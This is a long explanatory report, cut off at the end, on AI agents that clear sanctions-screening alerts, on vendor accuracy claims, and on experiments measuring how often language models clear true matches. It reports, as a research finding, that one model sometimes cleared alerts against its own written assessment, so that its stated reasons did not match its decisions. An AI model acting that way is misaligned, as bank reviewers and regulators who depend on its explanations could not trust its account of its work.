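# Letting AI agents clear low-risk sanctions and watchlist matches: the risk of error and the case for human review

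## What is a screening alert, and what does an AI agent do when it clears one?

Sanctions screening compares a firm's customers and payments with official lists of people, companies, ships and other parties with whom the law restricts dealings. Banks do most of this screening, and they use software because a large bank handles far more names than its staff could look up. When a name in the bank's records resembles a name on a list, the software raises an alert, which is a possible match that somebody has to confirm or rule out. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), issued by the Wolfsberg Group of thirteen large international banks, states that an alert does not by itself indicate sanctions risk.

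Most alerts concern the wrong person. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (2024), a study from Hana Bank in Seoul and Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, estimates that these false positives make up more than 90% of alerts. Clearing an alert means closing it as a false positive, after which the payment goes out or the account opens. Bank staff have traditionally done this work, but software firms now sell AI agents, programs built on large language models, that can do it instead.

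### The lists and what they forbid

Governments and the United Nations publish sanctions lists. In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which is part of the Treasury, publishes the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). The UK and the EU each keep their own. A bank's duties depend on where it operates. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's (CBUAE) guidance, *Sanctions Screening*, says banks must screen against the UN list and the UAE cabinet's terrorist list, and may add others. Many banks also buy commercial versions that merge the official lists and add alternative spellings.

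A listing usually freezes the listed person's assets. Property of a person on the SDN List is blocked if it is within US jurisdiction, and Americans generally may not do business with that person, as Ayash explains in *OFAC's SDN List*. British law on Russia has separate bans on dealing with a listed person's funds and on making funds available to them. Bank of Scotland breached both, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the UK Treasury's enforcement body. OFAC also blocks certain companies that are not on its lists because of who owns them, and name matching alone will not find those companies.

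US sanctions law relies mainly on strict liability, so OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a bank that neither knew nor had reason to know it was committing a violation, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*. OFAC considers aggravating and mitigating circumstances when deciding how to respond. Criminal cases typically require proof that the violation was wilful or knowing.

Banks also screen for politically exposed persons (PEPs) and adverse media, where matches have milder consequences. A PEP is someone who holds public office or is close to someone who does. If a bank confirms a PEP match, it must look more closely at the customer but may well keep them. Adverse-media screening searches for bad news about a customer and traditionally involves no official list. The National Law Review's *Wolfsberg Group Releases Guidance on Negative News Screening* explains that the results can help a bank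 decide whether to review the relationship. Wrongly clearing a PEP or media alert therefore usually means the bank misses a check, while wrongly clearing a sanctions alert can put it in breach as soon as money moves.

### From a name to an alert

Customer screening runs when a customer opens an account, and again when their details or the lists change; CBUAE requires it at least daily. Transaction screening runs before the money moves, and covers the sender, the recipient, the banks in between and free text such as the payment reference. The Wolfsberg Group considers live screening unnecessary for some domestic payments, because both banks have already checked their customers under the same law, whereas CBUAE wants every payment screened.

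The same name can be spelled in different ways, so the software uses fuzzy matching, which looks for close names as well as identical ones. The most common method uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. "Kim" and "Gim", for example, have a distance of one. A simple way to turn the distance into a score is to divide it by the length of the longer name and subtract the result from one.

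This method can miss names that have been transliterated differently. Abd al-Rahman and Abdurrahman are the same Arabic name, the latter in its Turkish spelling. Without the space and hyphen, each has eleven letters, of which two differ, so the score on that name alone is 9/11, or 82%. Software that raises alerts at 85% would not flag it. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested screening on synthetic customers with a somewhat different fuzzy score, also with a threshold of 85. The screen caught every listed person entered under an exact name but only 69% of those entered under Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. No reviewer, human or software, can correct a miss that never raised an alert. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises firms to ask whether their screening can handle spelling and transliteration variants.

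Some banks score other details as well as the name. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* reports a common Dutch weighting of 70% for the name and 15% each for date and place of birth. The date and place count only if they match exactly. Under those weights, a customer with a listed person's exact name but a different date and place of birth scores 70. A listed person loses 15 points if a clerk mistypes their birth date. Lowering the alert threshold produces more false positives, while raising it misses more listed people. OFAC's online search tool, *Sanctions List Search*, lets users set the threshold with a slider, but OFAC does not recommend a setting.

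Alerts from the software first go to level 1, the routine review. An analyst compares the two records under a written policy and either clears the alert or escalates it to level 2. There, an investigator enquires further and may ask for a birth certificate, a driving licence or a company's registration papers. If the records describe different parties, the bank releases the payment or opens the account. If they describe the same party, the bank checks whether a licence or exemption permits the dealing. If neither does, a US bank blocks the property when the rules require a freeze, or rejects the transaction when the rules prohibit it but no blocked person has an interest in it. OFAC requires the bank to report either step within ten business days and expects it to keep records of how it investigated the match.

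### One alert, worked by hand

Suppose a sanctions list has an entry for Dmitri Valkenov, and a bank has a customer called Dmitry Volkenov (both invented). Each name has fifteen characters, counting the space, and they differ in two of them, so the score is 87%. At a threshold of 85%, the software raises an alert, and a level 1 analyst opens it.

| Detail | List entry | Customer's file | Finding |
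|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Dmitri Valkenov | Dmitry Volkenov | Possibly the same name |
| Aliases | Dmitriy Valkenov; "Dima" | None | No help |
| Date of birth | 4 March 1968 | 22 September 1991 | Conflict |
| Nationality | Russian | Latvian | Different |

The policy in Huyut's test is one example of how to decide whether to clear an alert. It permits the analyst to do so only on clear evidence: either the customer's birth date is incompatible with every date in the entry, or the customer's name is a different name from every name and alias in the entry. Spelling and transliteration variants count as the same name.

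The analyst can't clear the alert on the name, because swapping an i for a y or an a for an o is an ordinary variation when Russian names are written in Latin letters. One alias is another spelling of the same name, and "Dima" is a weak alias, a nickname too common to confirm anything. The birth dates are enough to rule out a match because they are 23 years apart, which a typing error doesn't explain. The nationalities also differ, but the policy rightly doesn't accept that as sufficient. In the Bank of Scotland case, the listed person was a British citizen who opened the account with a UK passport. The analyst clears the alert and records the conflicting birth dates as the reason.

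The answer would be the opposite if the customer's file gave a birth date of 3 April 1968, which is the list entry's date with day and month swapped (03/04 for 04/03). The policy treats a swap as a minor discrepancy, not a conflict, so the alert would have to go to level 2 even though the nationalities still differ. A payment from a stranger would be harder to judge, because the bank might have no birth date for the sender. A missing date does not count as a conflict, and OFAC advises gathering more information from the parties.

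### Four kinds of software that can close an alert

Software can take over the analyst's decision in several ways, which differ in how much comparing the software does. A false hit list involves no comparing. It stores parties that the bank has already investigated and found not to match, and the screening software suppresses their later alerts. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* (2015) accepts this practice as legitimate as long as the bank keeps reassessing the entries. Once Mr Volkenov was on such a list, his next alert would not appear.

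A fixed rule makes a new comparison each time. "Clear if the birth date conflicts with every listed date" would clear the customer born in 1991 and escalate the one born in 1968, and anyone could check why. Fixed rules are weaker at comparing names. Huyut included customers who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different, similar-looking family name. The rule escalated every one that raised an alert, because a spelling score doesn't distinguish a different surname from a variant of the same one.

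A statistical score is a model's estimate of the probability that an alert is a true match. For Mr Volkenov's alert, it might be 1 in 5,000. The model learns from examples, such as thousands of pairs of names or the bank's own past decisions. The bank chooses a clearing threshold, and alerts that score below it close without review. The score comes with no explanation, and it is only as reliable as the examples the model learned from.

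A language-model agent reads the records and writes an answer in words. In Huyut's experiment, each model received the written policy, the customer's name, birth date and nationality, and the full list entry. It returned assessments of the name (same, variant or different) and the date (match, minor discrepancy or conflict), a decision and a reason. For Mr Volkenov, a correct answer would be "variant", "conflict" and "clear", with a sentence about the 23 years. Those models used only the information they were given. A fuller agent can also gather evidence before it decides, by opening the customer's file, querying a company register or searching the news. It can attempt the judgement about surnames that the rule cannot make. But the model generates the written reason as well as the decision, and the two may not agree. One of Huyut's models sometimes cleared alerts when its own assessments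 gave no ground for clearing them.

### Who makes the decision

Banks can use the same agent in very different ways. In a recommend-only arrangement, the agent proposes an outcome and a person decides every alert. This saves the bank time on each alert. It resembles four-eye review, in which one employee makes a decision and another approves it. But the Wolfsberg Group defines four-eye review as approval by at least two people, and here there is only one.

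Under auto-close, the agent's clearance takes effect without a person deciding on that alert. Some versions add sampled review, where staff later re-examine a portion of the cleared alerts. This helps staff find and correct faults in the agent, but it will rarely undo a particular error, because a payment released on Monday has gone by the time a reviewer opens the file on Friday. If the alert was about a customer's account, the bank can still freeze whatever is left in it.

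If the agent closes alerts without human review, people review only the alerts it escalates, and they discover a wrong clearance some other way, if at all. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), OFAC advised that human intervention becomes "critical" when software flags transactions unrelated to a sanctions target. OFAC gave that advice more than a decade ago, about software that matched names.

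### What "low-risk" can mean

Proposals to let agents close alerts usually limit the agents to low-risk alerts. "Low-risk" can describe the match, the customer or the list, and an alert may be low-risk in one sense but not in another.

Applied to a match, "low-risk" means that the customer is unlikely to be the listed person. This sense bears most directly on whether to clear an alert. An alert is safe to clear when there is evidence that the two people differ, and a low spelling score is rather poor evidence of that, though people often rely on it. For example, Dmitry Volkenov, born in 1991, scores 87% and is safe to clear, while an Abdurrahman who scores 82% and shares the listed man's birth date may be the listed man.

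When "low-risk" describes a customer, it often refers to the bank's general rating, which might be low for a pensioner with modest savings whom nobody suspects of money laundering. A low rating may make a true match less probable, but it does not make payments to a sanctioned customer lawful. OFSI penalised Bank of Scotland for 24 payments, including 20 withdrawals that totalled £1,383.39, and all 20 counted as breaches. CBUAE says explicitly that banks may use a risk-based approach to add controls above the legal minimum, but not to excuse a failure to screen.

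An alert may also be considered low-risk because of the list it comes from. A PEP alert looks less serious than a sanctions alert because a bank can still deal with a customer who is a PEP, so a bank might reasonably begin its automation there. The Bank of Scotland case shows why it should do so carefully. The customer was under UK sanctions, but the passport spelled the name differently from the sanctions list, and the bank's sanctions screening raised no alert. Its PEP screening raised one the day after the account opened, because the commercial PEP list contained the variant spelling. The PEP alert was therefore the bank's only automatic warning about a sanctioned customer. OFSI pointed out that many sanctioned individuals are also PEPs, so the overlap was not unusual.

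### An invented bank and its two error rates

A hypothetical bank's screening raises 100,000 alerts a year, of which 100 are true matches. The bank gives all the alerts to an agent, which clears 95,000 and escalates 5,000. Two of the cleared alerts are true matches.

| | True matches | False positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 98 | 4,902 | 5,000 |
| Cleared | 2 | 94,998 | 95,000 |
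| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of true matches that the agent cleared, which is 2 out of 100, or 2%. The wrong-clearance rate is the share of cleared alerts that were true matches, which is the same 2 mistakes out of 95,000, or 1 in 47,500. The 2% miss rate is an assumption, but it is close to what Huyut measured for three language models on synthetic customers.

A bank that sees only the wrong-clearance rate will overestimate the agent. More than 99.99% of the agent's clearances are correct, but almost any method would score well on this measure because true matches are so rare. A program that cleared all 100,000 alerts unread would be right 99.9% of the time, with a wrong-clearance rate of 1 in 1,000, even though its miss rate would be 100%. The wrong-clearance rate also changes with the number of true matches, even if the agent's miss rate stays the same.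 If only 50 of the alerts were true matches and the agent still missed 2% of them, its wrong-clearance rate would halve, to about 1 in 95,000.

The wrong-clearance rate is mainly useful for working out how many cleared alerts a reviewer would have to open before finding a mistake. The miss rate gives the chance that the agent will wrongly clear a listed person's alert. Neither rate includes listed people whose names never raised an alert.

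## Why do firms want agents to close alerts without review, and what do their figures show?

In the invented bank, the agent cleared 95,000 alerts that analysts would otherwise have opened. At ten minutes each, that saves about 15,800 hours a year, roughly the work of nine full-time analysts. If the agent only recommended clearances and an analyst took two minutes to check each one, the bank would save almost 3,200 fewer hours, because analysts would spend that time approving decisions that are nearly all correct.

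Castellum.AI, which sells a screening agent called Arbiter, claims in *Agentic AI* that agents remove the need for manual level 1 review. It says a bank can then take on more customers without hiring in proportion, and analysts can spend their time on difficult cases. It also promises faster account openings, but gives no measurement of how long screening delays them now.

Some advocates argue that automation would make screening safer as well as cheaper. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*, written with the software seller Silent Eight, attributes backlogs and "critical alerts being missed" to the volume of manual work. According to FTI Consulting's *Beyond Speculation* (2026), messy payment data and regulatory pressure lead banks to set low alert thresholds, and the resulting false positives draw staff away from high-risk work. FTI suggests that an agent could send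 low-risk alerts for automatic closure and pass the rest to investigators. The argument is plausible, though neither article measures how many true matches overworked analysts miss. A bank could also use the time it saves to lower its alert threshold. If it lowered the threshold from 85% to 80%, its software would flag the Abdurrahman who scored 82% and previously raised no alert.

### Payments that cannot wait

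The case for closing alerts without review is strongest for instant payments, which must clear within ten seconds. A bank that can't resolve an alert in that time either rejects the payment or sends it as an ordinary transfer.

For a 2022 impact assessment, payment firms told the European Commission that screening flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros, but almost no ordinary transfers. Up to 99.8% of the alerts were false positives. At the volumes then, each percentage point of rejected payments meant that about 150,000 payments did not reach the recipient. Some firms said this was one reason they delayed offering instant payments across borders. The Commission's public factsheet, *Instant Payments* (2022), gives only the top of the range, 9.4%.

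In a survey covered by FF News, 54% of banks reported a surge in rejected instant payments because of sanctions screening, and two-thirds planned to use AI to reduce false positives. An agent that only recommends a decision would not help them much, because nobody can compare two records and approve a clearance in ten seconds. Once an alert is raised, the bank has to either refuse the payment or let software decide, though it could also change its screening to raise fewer alerts. The ECB's *Instant payments and sanctions screening* (2021) reports a task force's preliminary finding that the screening framework had to change, and the Commission later proposed a harmonised procedure.

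### Where the figure of 90 to 95% comes from

Sellers often justify automation with a figure of 90 or 95%, but these figures don't all measure the same thing. In Sayari's *Top 3 U.S. Bank* (2026), a software seller's case study, 90–95% is the share of analysts' time spent on false positives, and the only source given is "industry benchmark". LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *LexisNexis Bridger Insight XG* (2026), a brochure for screening software, puts false positives at 90% of alerts and cites the company's own 2021 study. *SEPA Instant Payments and the End of Batch Screening* credits McKinsey with a figure of up to 90%, but for transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns of payments rather than comparing names with a list.

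The Commission's 99.8% is the best-sourced figure, because the Commission is an official body and explained that the figure came from payment firms' replies to a consultation and from industry feedback. But it is a maximum for one kind of payment, and the firms supplied the numbers themselves. The share is above 99.6% for sanctions alerts generally, according to a separate FF News article. Both figures are consistent with the Hana Bank study's estimate of more than 90%.

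"Over 90%" is therefore a reasonable minimum for the share of alerts that are false positives, but the share can exceed 95%. A few percentage points greatly change the number of true matches. If 95% of 100,000 alerts are false positives, 5,000 are true matches, but if 99.8% are false positives, only 200 are true matches. The share also depends partly on where the bank sets its alert threshold.

### What three sellers claim

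SymphonyAI, Quantifind and Castellum.AI have all published results for their agents. The figures are the companies' own claims, without an independent audit.

SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept trial at an unnamed large US financial institution, which intended to move to live use afterwards. SymphonyAI claims that its agents agreed with investigators in over 98% of cases, reduced false positives by 99% and cut manual effort by 90%. Fifty agents running in parallel decided more than 300 alerts an hour, or about ten minutes per alert for each agent. That is much faster than the 100 minutes or more that SymphonyAI says an investigation could often take, but far too slow for an instant payment. The agents worked from public information, without full access to the institution's internal data. SymphonyAI's *From hours to minutes* (October 2025) reports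 the same results, so the 2026 version does not add a second test. Neither gives a miss rate or the number of true matches in the trial.

Quantifind (2026) reports on a deployment that evaluated two million people and organisations. Its agents generated 26,780 risk cases, escalated 2,658 to analysts and automatically closed the other 24,122, or about 90%. Quantifind claims that 98% of the escalated matches were correct, and 96% in what it calls operational deployments. If about a tenth of the cases were genuine, the cases were probably not the raw name alerts that a sanctions screen produces. The company does not report how many of the 24,122 closed cases were genuine.

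Castellum.AI claims that its Arbiter agent can resolve 95% of alerts and cut review time by 83%, according to FinTech Global's *Castellum.AI brings AI inside AML screening* (2026). These figures cover sanctions, PEP, adverse-media and other alerts together. Cross (2026), in *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*, notes that they come from the company's own testing and advises banks to try the agent on their own data before relying on the figures. The company also uses the 83% figure in two different ways. Its home page, *Agentic Screening and Alert Resolution*, gives it as the share of level 1 and level 2 alerts that the agents resolve, while *Explainable AI Agents for AML Alerts* gives it as the cut in review time and also reports a 94% cut in false positives.

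*Scaling L1 Alert Resolution with AI Agents* gives more detail about one Castellum.AI customer, a Fortune 50 company that is apparently not a bank. The company screens its suppliers and distributors and handles more than 30,000 alerts a year. Arbiter eliminated 80% of the false positives and saved analysts over 4,000 hours, or about ten minutes for each alert it removed. Castellum.AI says the handling of true matches did not get worse, but gives no figure for them.

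These claims make it credible that agents can save a lot of work, but they don't show how often the agents clear a true match.

### Why agreement says little about safety

Agreement with investigators mostly measures how the agent handles false positives, rather than how safe it is, because nearly all alerts are false positives. The table compares the invented bank's agent with the program that clears every alert unread. Both are scored against a perfect reviewer, who identifies all 100 true matches and clears everything else, so escalating a false positive counts as a disagreement.

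| Measure | The bank's agent | Program that clears everything |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed without review | 95% | 100% |
| False positives removed | 95.1% | 100% |
| Agreement with a perfect reviewer | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| True matches caught | 98 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Miss rate | 2% | 100% |

The program scores better than the agent on each of the first three measures, which are the kind sellers publish. The agent scores worse because it escalated 4,902 false positives, although a cautious agent should escalate alerts when it is unsure. A bank that chose its software by agreement rate would choose the program, even though it misses every true match.

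An agreement rate of 98% would leave up to 2,000 disagreements in the hypothetical bank, 20 times the number of true matches. The agent could have escalated all of those alerts unnecessarily and let no listed person through, or it could have cleared all 100 true matches among them and let every listed person through. A buyer therefore needs to know how many of the disputed alerts the agent escalated and how many it cleared.

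Precision has a different weakness, because it covers only the escalated cases. In Quantifind's deployment, 98% of the 2,658 escalations, or about 2,605, were correct. If 1% of the closed cases were also genuine, the agents would have wrongly closed 241 cases, more than 8% of all the genuine ones, and their precision would still be 98%. An agent can raise its precision by escalating only the most obvious matches, but a bank screening for sanctions wants the less obvious ones escalated too.

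Human investigators also make mistakes, and an agreement rate counts a shared mistake as a success. This is a particular concern when the software learns from past decisions. Standard Chartered's *We've partnered with regulatory technology firm Silent Eight* describes a project to improve name screening by analysing historical case decisions. If a bank's analysts had habitually cleared one spelling of an Arabic name too quickly, a model trained on their decisions could learn to make the same mistake.

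### Evidence from live use

Some banks have gone beyond trials. Silent Eight (2024) announced that HSBC, which already used its tools for name screening and adverse media, would also adopt its automated closure of transaction alerts. Castellum.AI has built Arbiter into LexisNexis's Bridger Insight XG, which thousands of banks and financial technology firms use, though they may not all have switched Arbiter on. FTI Consulting says the adoption of AI agents is still at an early stage.

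Supervisors' accounts are more cautious. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2021) collects case studies from six banks, one of which applied machine learning to name screening. According to a summary by Fintech Hong Kong, that bank wanted software that would recommend whether to escalate or close an alert and explain why. The authority published a further report in June 2026. Rowena (2026), in *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI*, writes that most Hong Kong banks now use AI somewhere in risk or compliance, but few use autonomous agents in their core detection systems. According to the report, AI is expected to assist investigators in the immediate future.

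One global bank in the 2026 report cut false positives by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. Those results concern transaction monitoring, so they don't show how well an agent clears sanctions alerts. But unlike the three sellers, the bank reported what its system caught as well as the work it saved.

No bank or supervisor appears to have published a miss rate for an agent that closes sanctions alerts in live use. Banks may have such figures from internal tests. Without access to these, outsiders have to rely on vendors' claims and on independent experiments, which so far use synthetic customers.

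### What a seller would have to publish

The most important figure that sellers leave out is the miss rate. They should publish it with the share of alerts the agent escalates, since an agent could have a miss rate of zero by escalating everything. A bank could then see how much work it would save and what risk it would take.

The seller also has to say how many true matches it tested, because an ordinary trial may contain hardly any. At SymphonyAI's rate of 300 alerts an hour, a ten-hour trial would cover 3,000 alerts. If one alert in 1,000 were a true match, as at the invented bank, those 3,000 would include about three. An agent that missed half of all true matches would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. A useful test needs many more true matches than normal traffic supplies, so the seller would have to add known ones.

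A buyer needs to know how the seller established which alerts were true matches. Past clearances are a weak standard because they may never have been checked. Identity documents and full level 2 investigations are better evidence. The people who decide the correct answers should do so without seeing the agent's answers, since its written reasons could influence them.

The seller should also break down the results by the script in which the listed person's name was originally written. Suppose a test includes 100 true matches, ten of them with names transliterated from Arabic. If the agent misses two of those ten and none of the other 90, its overall miss rate is 2%, but its miss rate for the Arabic names is 20%. A bank with many customers from the Gulf would need the second figure. Ten cases are too few to measure that rate precisely, so the seller would also have to report the number of true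 matches tested in each group.

Results for each list matter because wrongly clearing a sanctions alert is more serious than wrongly clearing a PEP or adverse-media alert. A pooled figure like Castellum.AI's 95% does not separate them. If most of the tested alerts came from media searches, the figure would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles sanctions alerts.

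## How often do language models clear a true match, and why?

Researchers have started to publish how often language models clear true matches, a figure that sellers leave out. In the public experiment closest to a level 1 analyst's work, three language models cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the true matches, while a simple rule that applied the same written policy cleared none. In tests on other watchlist records, models missed anywhere from under 1% to more than a third of true matches, depending on the model, its instructions and the records it compared.

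### Comparing company names and addresses

Part of an analyst's job is to judge whether two differently written names refer to the same party. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured how well language models do this. Both work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper gives their own views. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each in turn with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a different way of writing the same name or address, and a similar-looking entry that was really different. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" had to match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write the difficult pairs, and eight models from four other developers then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

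The best conventional method was a fuzzy score that chooses among several ways of comparing spelling, applied after software had standardised abbreviations such as "Ltd". Averaged over alert thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than this method and found 11% more true matches. The four smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and detected true matches as well as the larger ones did. Fuzzy methods gave high scores to difficult pairs, whether the names were different or variants of the same name. The language models mostly scored the different names below 10 and the variants above 90, so changing the threshold hardly affected their results.

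The miss rate can't be worked out from an 11% improvement alone, because it also depends on how many true matches the fuzzy method found. If that method had found 85 of 100, 11% more would be about 94, with about six still missing. Allen and Hatfield also left out the names of people, because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which they did not set out to study. The main languages of the ten countries in their study all use the Latin alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The models saw one name or address at a time, without a birth date or a policy. The study is good evidence about company names in Western spelling, but weak evidence about whether an agent would recognise a transliterated personal name such as Abdurrahman.

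The larger models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching, at almost half a second per comparison. At that speed, comparing one customer with the 7,103 people on the list that Huyut used would take about 53 minutes. A faster method therefore has to pick out the possible matches first. Allen and Hatfield tried giving a model only the pairs with a fuzzy score between 45 and 98. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy, although they chose the two limits by looking at their own results.

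### Why a higher score can hide more misses

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on real records. The organisation OpenSanctions merges sanctions and PEP lists into one database, and its analysts decide whether entries from different lists describe the same party. The paper collected 755,540 of these decisions, covering 293 sources from 31 countries. It compared nine language models with the rule-based matcher that helps the analysts, using samples of up to 10,000 pairs.

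They ranked the methods mainly by F1, a score that combines precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, with recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Method | Recall | Miss rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 99.4% | 0.6% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
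| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.7% | 1.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Small DeepSeek model, original instructions | 99.3% | 0.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| Small DeepSeek model, optimised instructions | 97.9% | 2.1% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a higher F1 than the rule-based matcher because it rarely declared a false match, yet it missed almost 14 times as many true ones. The two DeepSeek rows show the same effect within a single model. When Smith and colleagues used software to search for better instructions, the new wording raised F1 by half a point but tripled the miss rate. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but wrongly clearing a match is more serious for a bank than wrongly escalating one, because it may break the law, while an escalation only takes some of an investigator's time.

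The rule does well on recall because Smith and colleagues set its threshold very low, at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this also produces many wrong matches. The rule even gave a score of 0.98 to a pair of men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, who have different fathers and different national identity numbers. Language models are much better at detecting such conflicts, so they could save investigators a lot of work.

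In the OpenSanctions data, which is not a sample of a bank's alerts, 76.9% of the pairs are true matches, compared with 0.1% of the alerts at the invented bank. This difference directly affects precision and F1, but not recall. GPT-4o wrongly declared a match in about 4% of the pairs that were different. At that rate, it would unnecessarily escalate about 4,000 of the invented bank's 99,900 false positives. If it also found 99 of the 100 true matches, its precision would be about 2% and its F1 about 5%, even though its error rates were unchanged.

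Both records in an OpenSanctions pair come from official or other published sources and may include aliases, identity numbers and political offices, while a bank often has less information about its customer. The labels are also analysts' judgements based on incomplete evidence. OpenSanctions' analysts would rather leave two records separate than merge them wrongly, so some pairs they labelled as different may describe the same person.

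### A queue with few true matches

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a more realistic mix of cases from TikTok Pay, the video app's payment service. The test used 11,846 real cases in the order they arose. Each case paired a user with a person on a watchlist, and only 156 (1.3%) were true matches.

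At TikTok Pay, GPT-4o on its own found 70.5% of the true matches and missed 46 people. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 55. GPT-4o also wrongly flagged about 35% of the users who did not match. In the OpenSanctions test, GPT-4o missed fewer than 1% of the true matches. One possible reason for the difference is that Smith and colleagues told their models to answer "same" unless they found a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o at TikTok Pay worked from general knowledge, without any adaptation to the task. The TikTok Pay records may also have been harder to compare. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations, but they show that a bank can't assume a model's miss rate on one task will hold on another.

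ARIA, an agent built by He and colleagues, checks its reasoning, asks a compliance expert when it is unsure, and stores the answers for use in later cases. When limited to 50 questions, it missed 31 of the 156 true matches, and with a limit of 1,000 it missed 17. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions and still missed nine, taking less than half a minute per case, compared with about 12 minutes for an expert working alone.

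Several of the researchers worked for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, so this was not an independent test. He and colleagues also report that the human experts found every match and raised no false alarms, which suggests that the experts' decisions served as the answer key. If so, the figures cannot show true matches that the experts missed.

### A test of the whole level 1 decision

Huyut, who works at the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, tested the decision that a level 1 analyst makes, under the written policy used to settle Mr Volkenov's alert. Huyut screened 12,200 invented customers against a watchlist of 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. The customers included 1,200 who represented listed people.

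The listed people's names appeared in six forms: as listed, as an alias, in a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, in a Turkish rendering of a Cyrillic name, with the words reordered or one dropped, and with typing errors. Half of these customers had a birth date that matched the list. The other half had a small discrepancy that, under the policy, the reviewer must ignore: a swapped day and month, a year off by one, or one wrong digit in the day.

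The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years before or after every listed birth date. Others had a listed person's birth date and a similar but different family name. The rest were a general population with common Turkish names or names recombined from the lists.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B decided the alerts. All three are open-weight models, so a bank can run them on its own computers and keep customer data in-house. Huyut compared them with three fixed rules. The first escalated every alert, and the second, the exact-date rule, escalated only alerts with an exact birth-date match. The third, the policy rule, cleared every alert with a conflicting birth date and escalated the rest. The exact-date rule missed 49% of the listed people because it ignored the policy's tolerance for small discrepancies.

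Huyut sealed a record of the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study's data, so that the results could not influence the choice of test. To pass the main safety test, a model's miss rate had to be less than 2 percentage points above the policy rule's. To allow for chance variation in the sample, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to be below 2 points. All three models passed. DeepSeek missed 1.9% of the listed people who raised an alert, Qwen 2.2% and Gemma 1.5%, compared with 1.8% for the policy rule.

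But the policy rule should not have missed anyone, because it cleared only matches with conflicting birth dates, and Huyut had not meant to give any listed person a conflicting date. Huyut traced the misses to a fault in the program that generated the customers. When changing one digit of the day gave an impossible or very late day, the program set the day to 18. A listed person born on 30 March could become a customer born on 18 March, which is a conflict under the policy.

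The fault affected 21 customers. When the policy rule cleared them, it followed the policy, but the analysis counted each clearance as a miss. The models escalated almost all of them, contrary to the policy, and the analysis counted that as a success. The fault therefore made the rule look worse than it was and allowed the models to pass. Huyut left these customers out and repeated the analysis:

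| Method | Listed people cleared, of 1,097 | Miss rate | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0% | 1,653 |
| Policy rule | 0 | 0% | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 1.9% | 206 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 2.2% | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 1.6% | 7 |

None of the models passes the safety test on the corrected data. The confidence intervals for the gap between each model's miss rate and the rule's reach 2.9 points for DeepSeek, 3.2 for Qwen and 2.5 for Gemma. All three intervals lie entirely above zero, so the models did miss more listed people than the rule, but the results do not prove that any model's true miss rate is more than 2 points above the rule's. Huyut made the correction after seeing the results, which normally weakens a finding, but the reason for it is easy to check and Huyut reports the results with and without it.

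The rule's perfect score depends partly on how Huyut built the test. Apart from the 21 faulty records, no listed person had a birth date that conflicted with the list. Real customer files contain worse errors. If a clerk typed 1986 instead of 1968 for a listed person, the rule would clear that person every time. The rule also needs a birth date, which a payment message may not contain.

Even so, as the last column shows, the policy rule alone spared investigators 82% of the innocent customers without missing a listed person. Gemma raised that to more than 99% but made 17 wrong clearances. Most of the additional customers it spared had a different family name, which the rule cannot judge. A seller that compared its agent only with manual review would credit the agent with all the work saved, including the large part that a simple date comparison could save.

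### Small date differences read as conflicts

Huyut sorted the wrong clearances by what each model had written about the name and the birth date before it decided:

| Model | Wrong clearances | Called the date a conflict | Called the name different | Cleared despite its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

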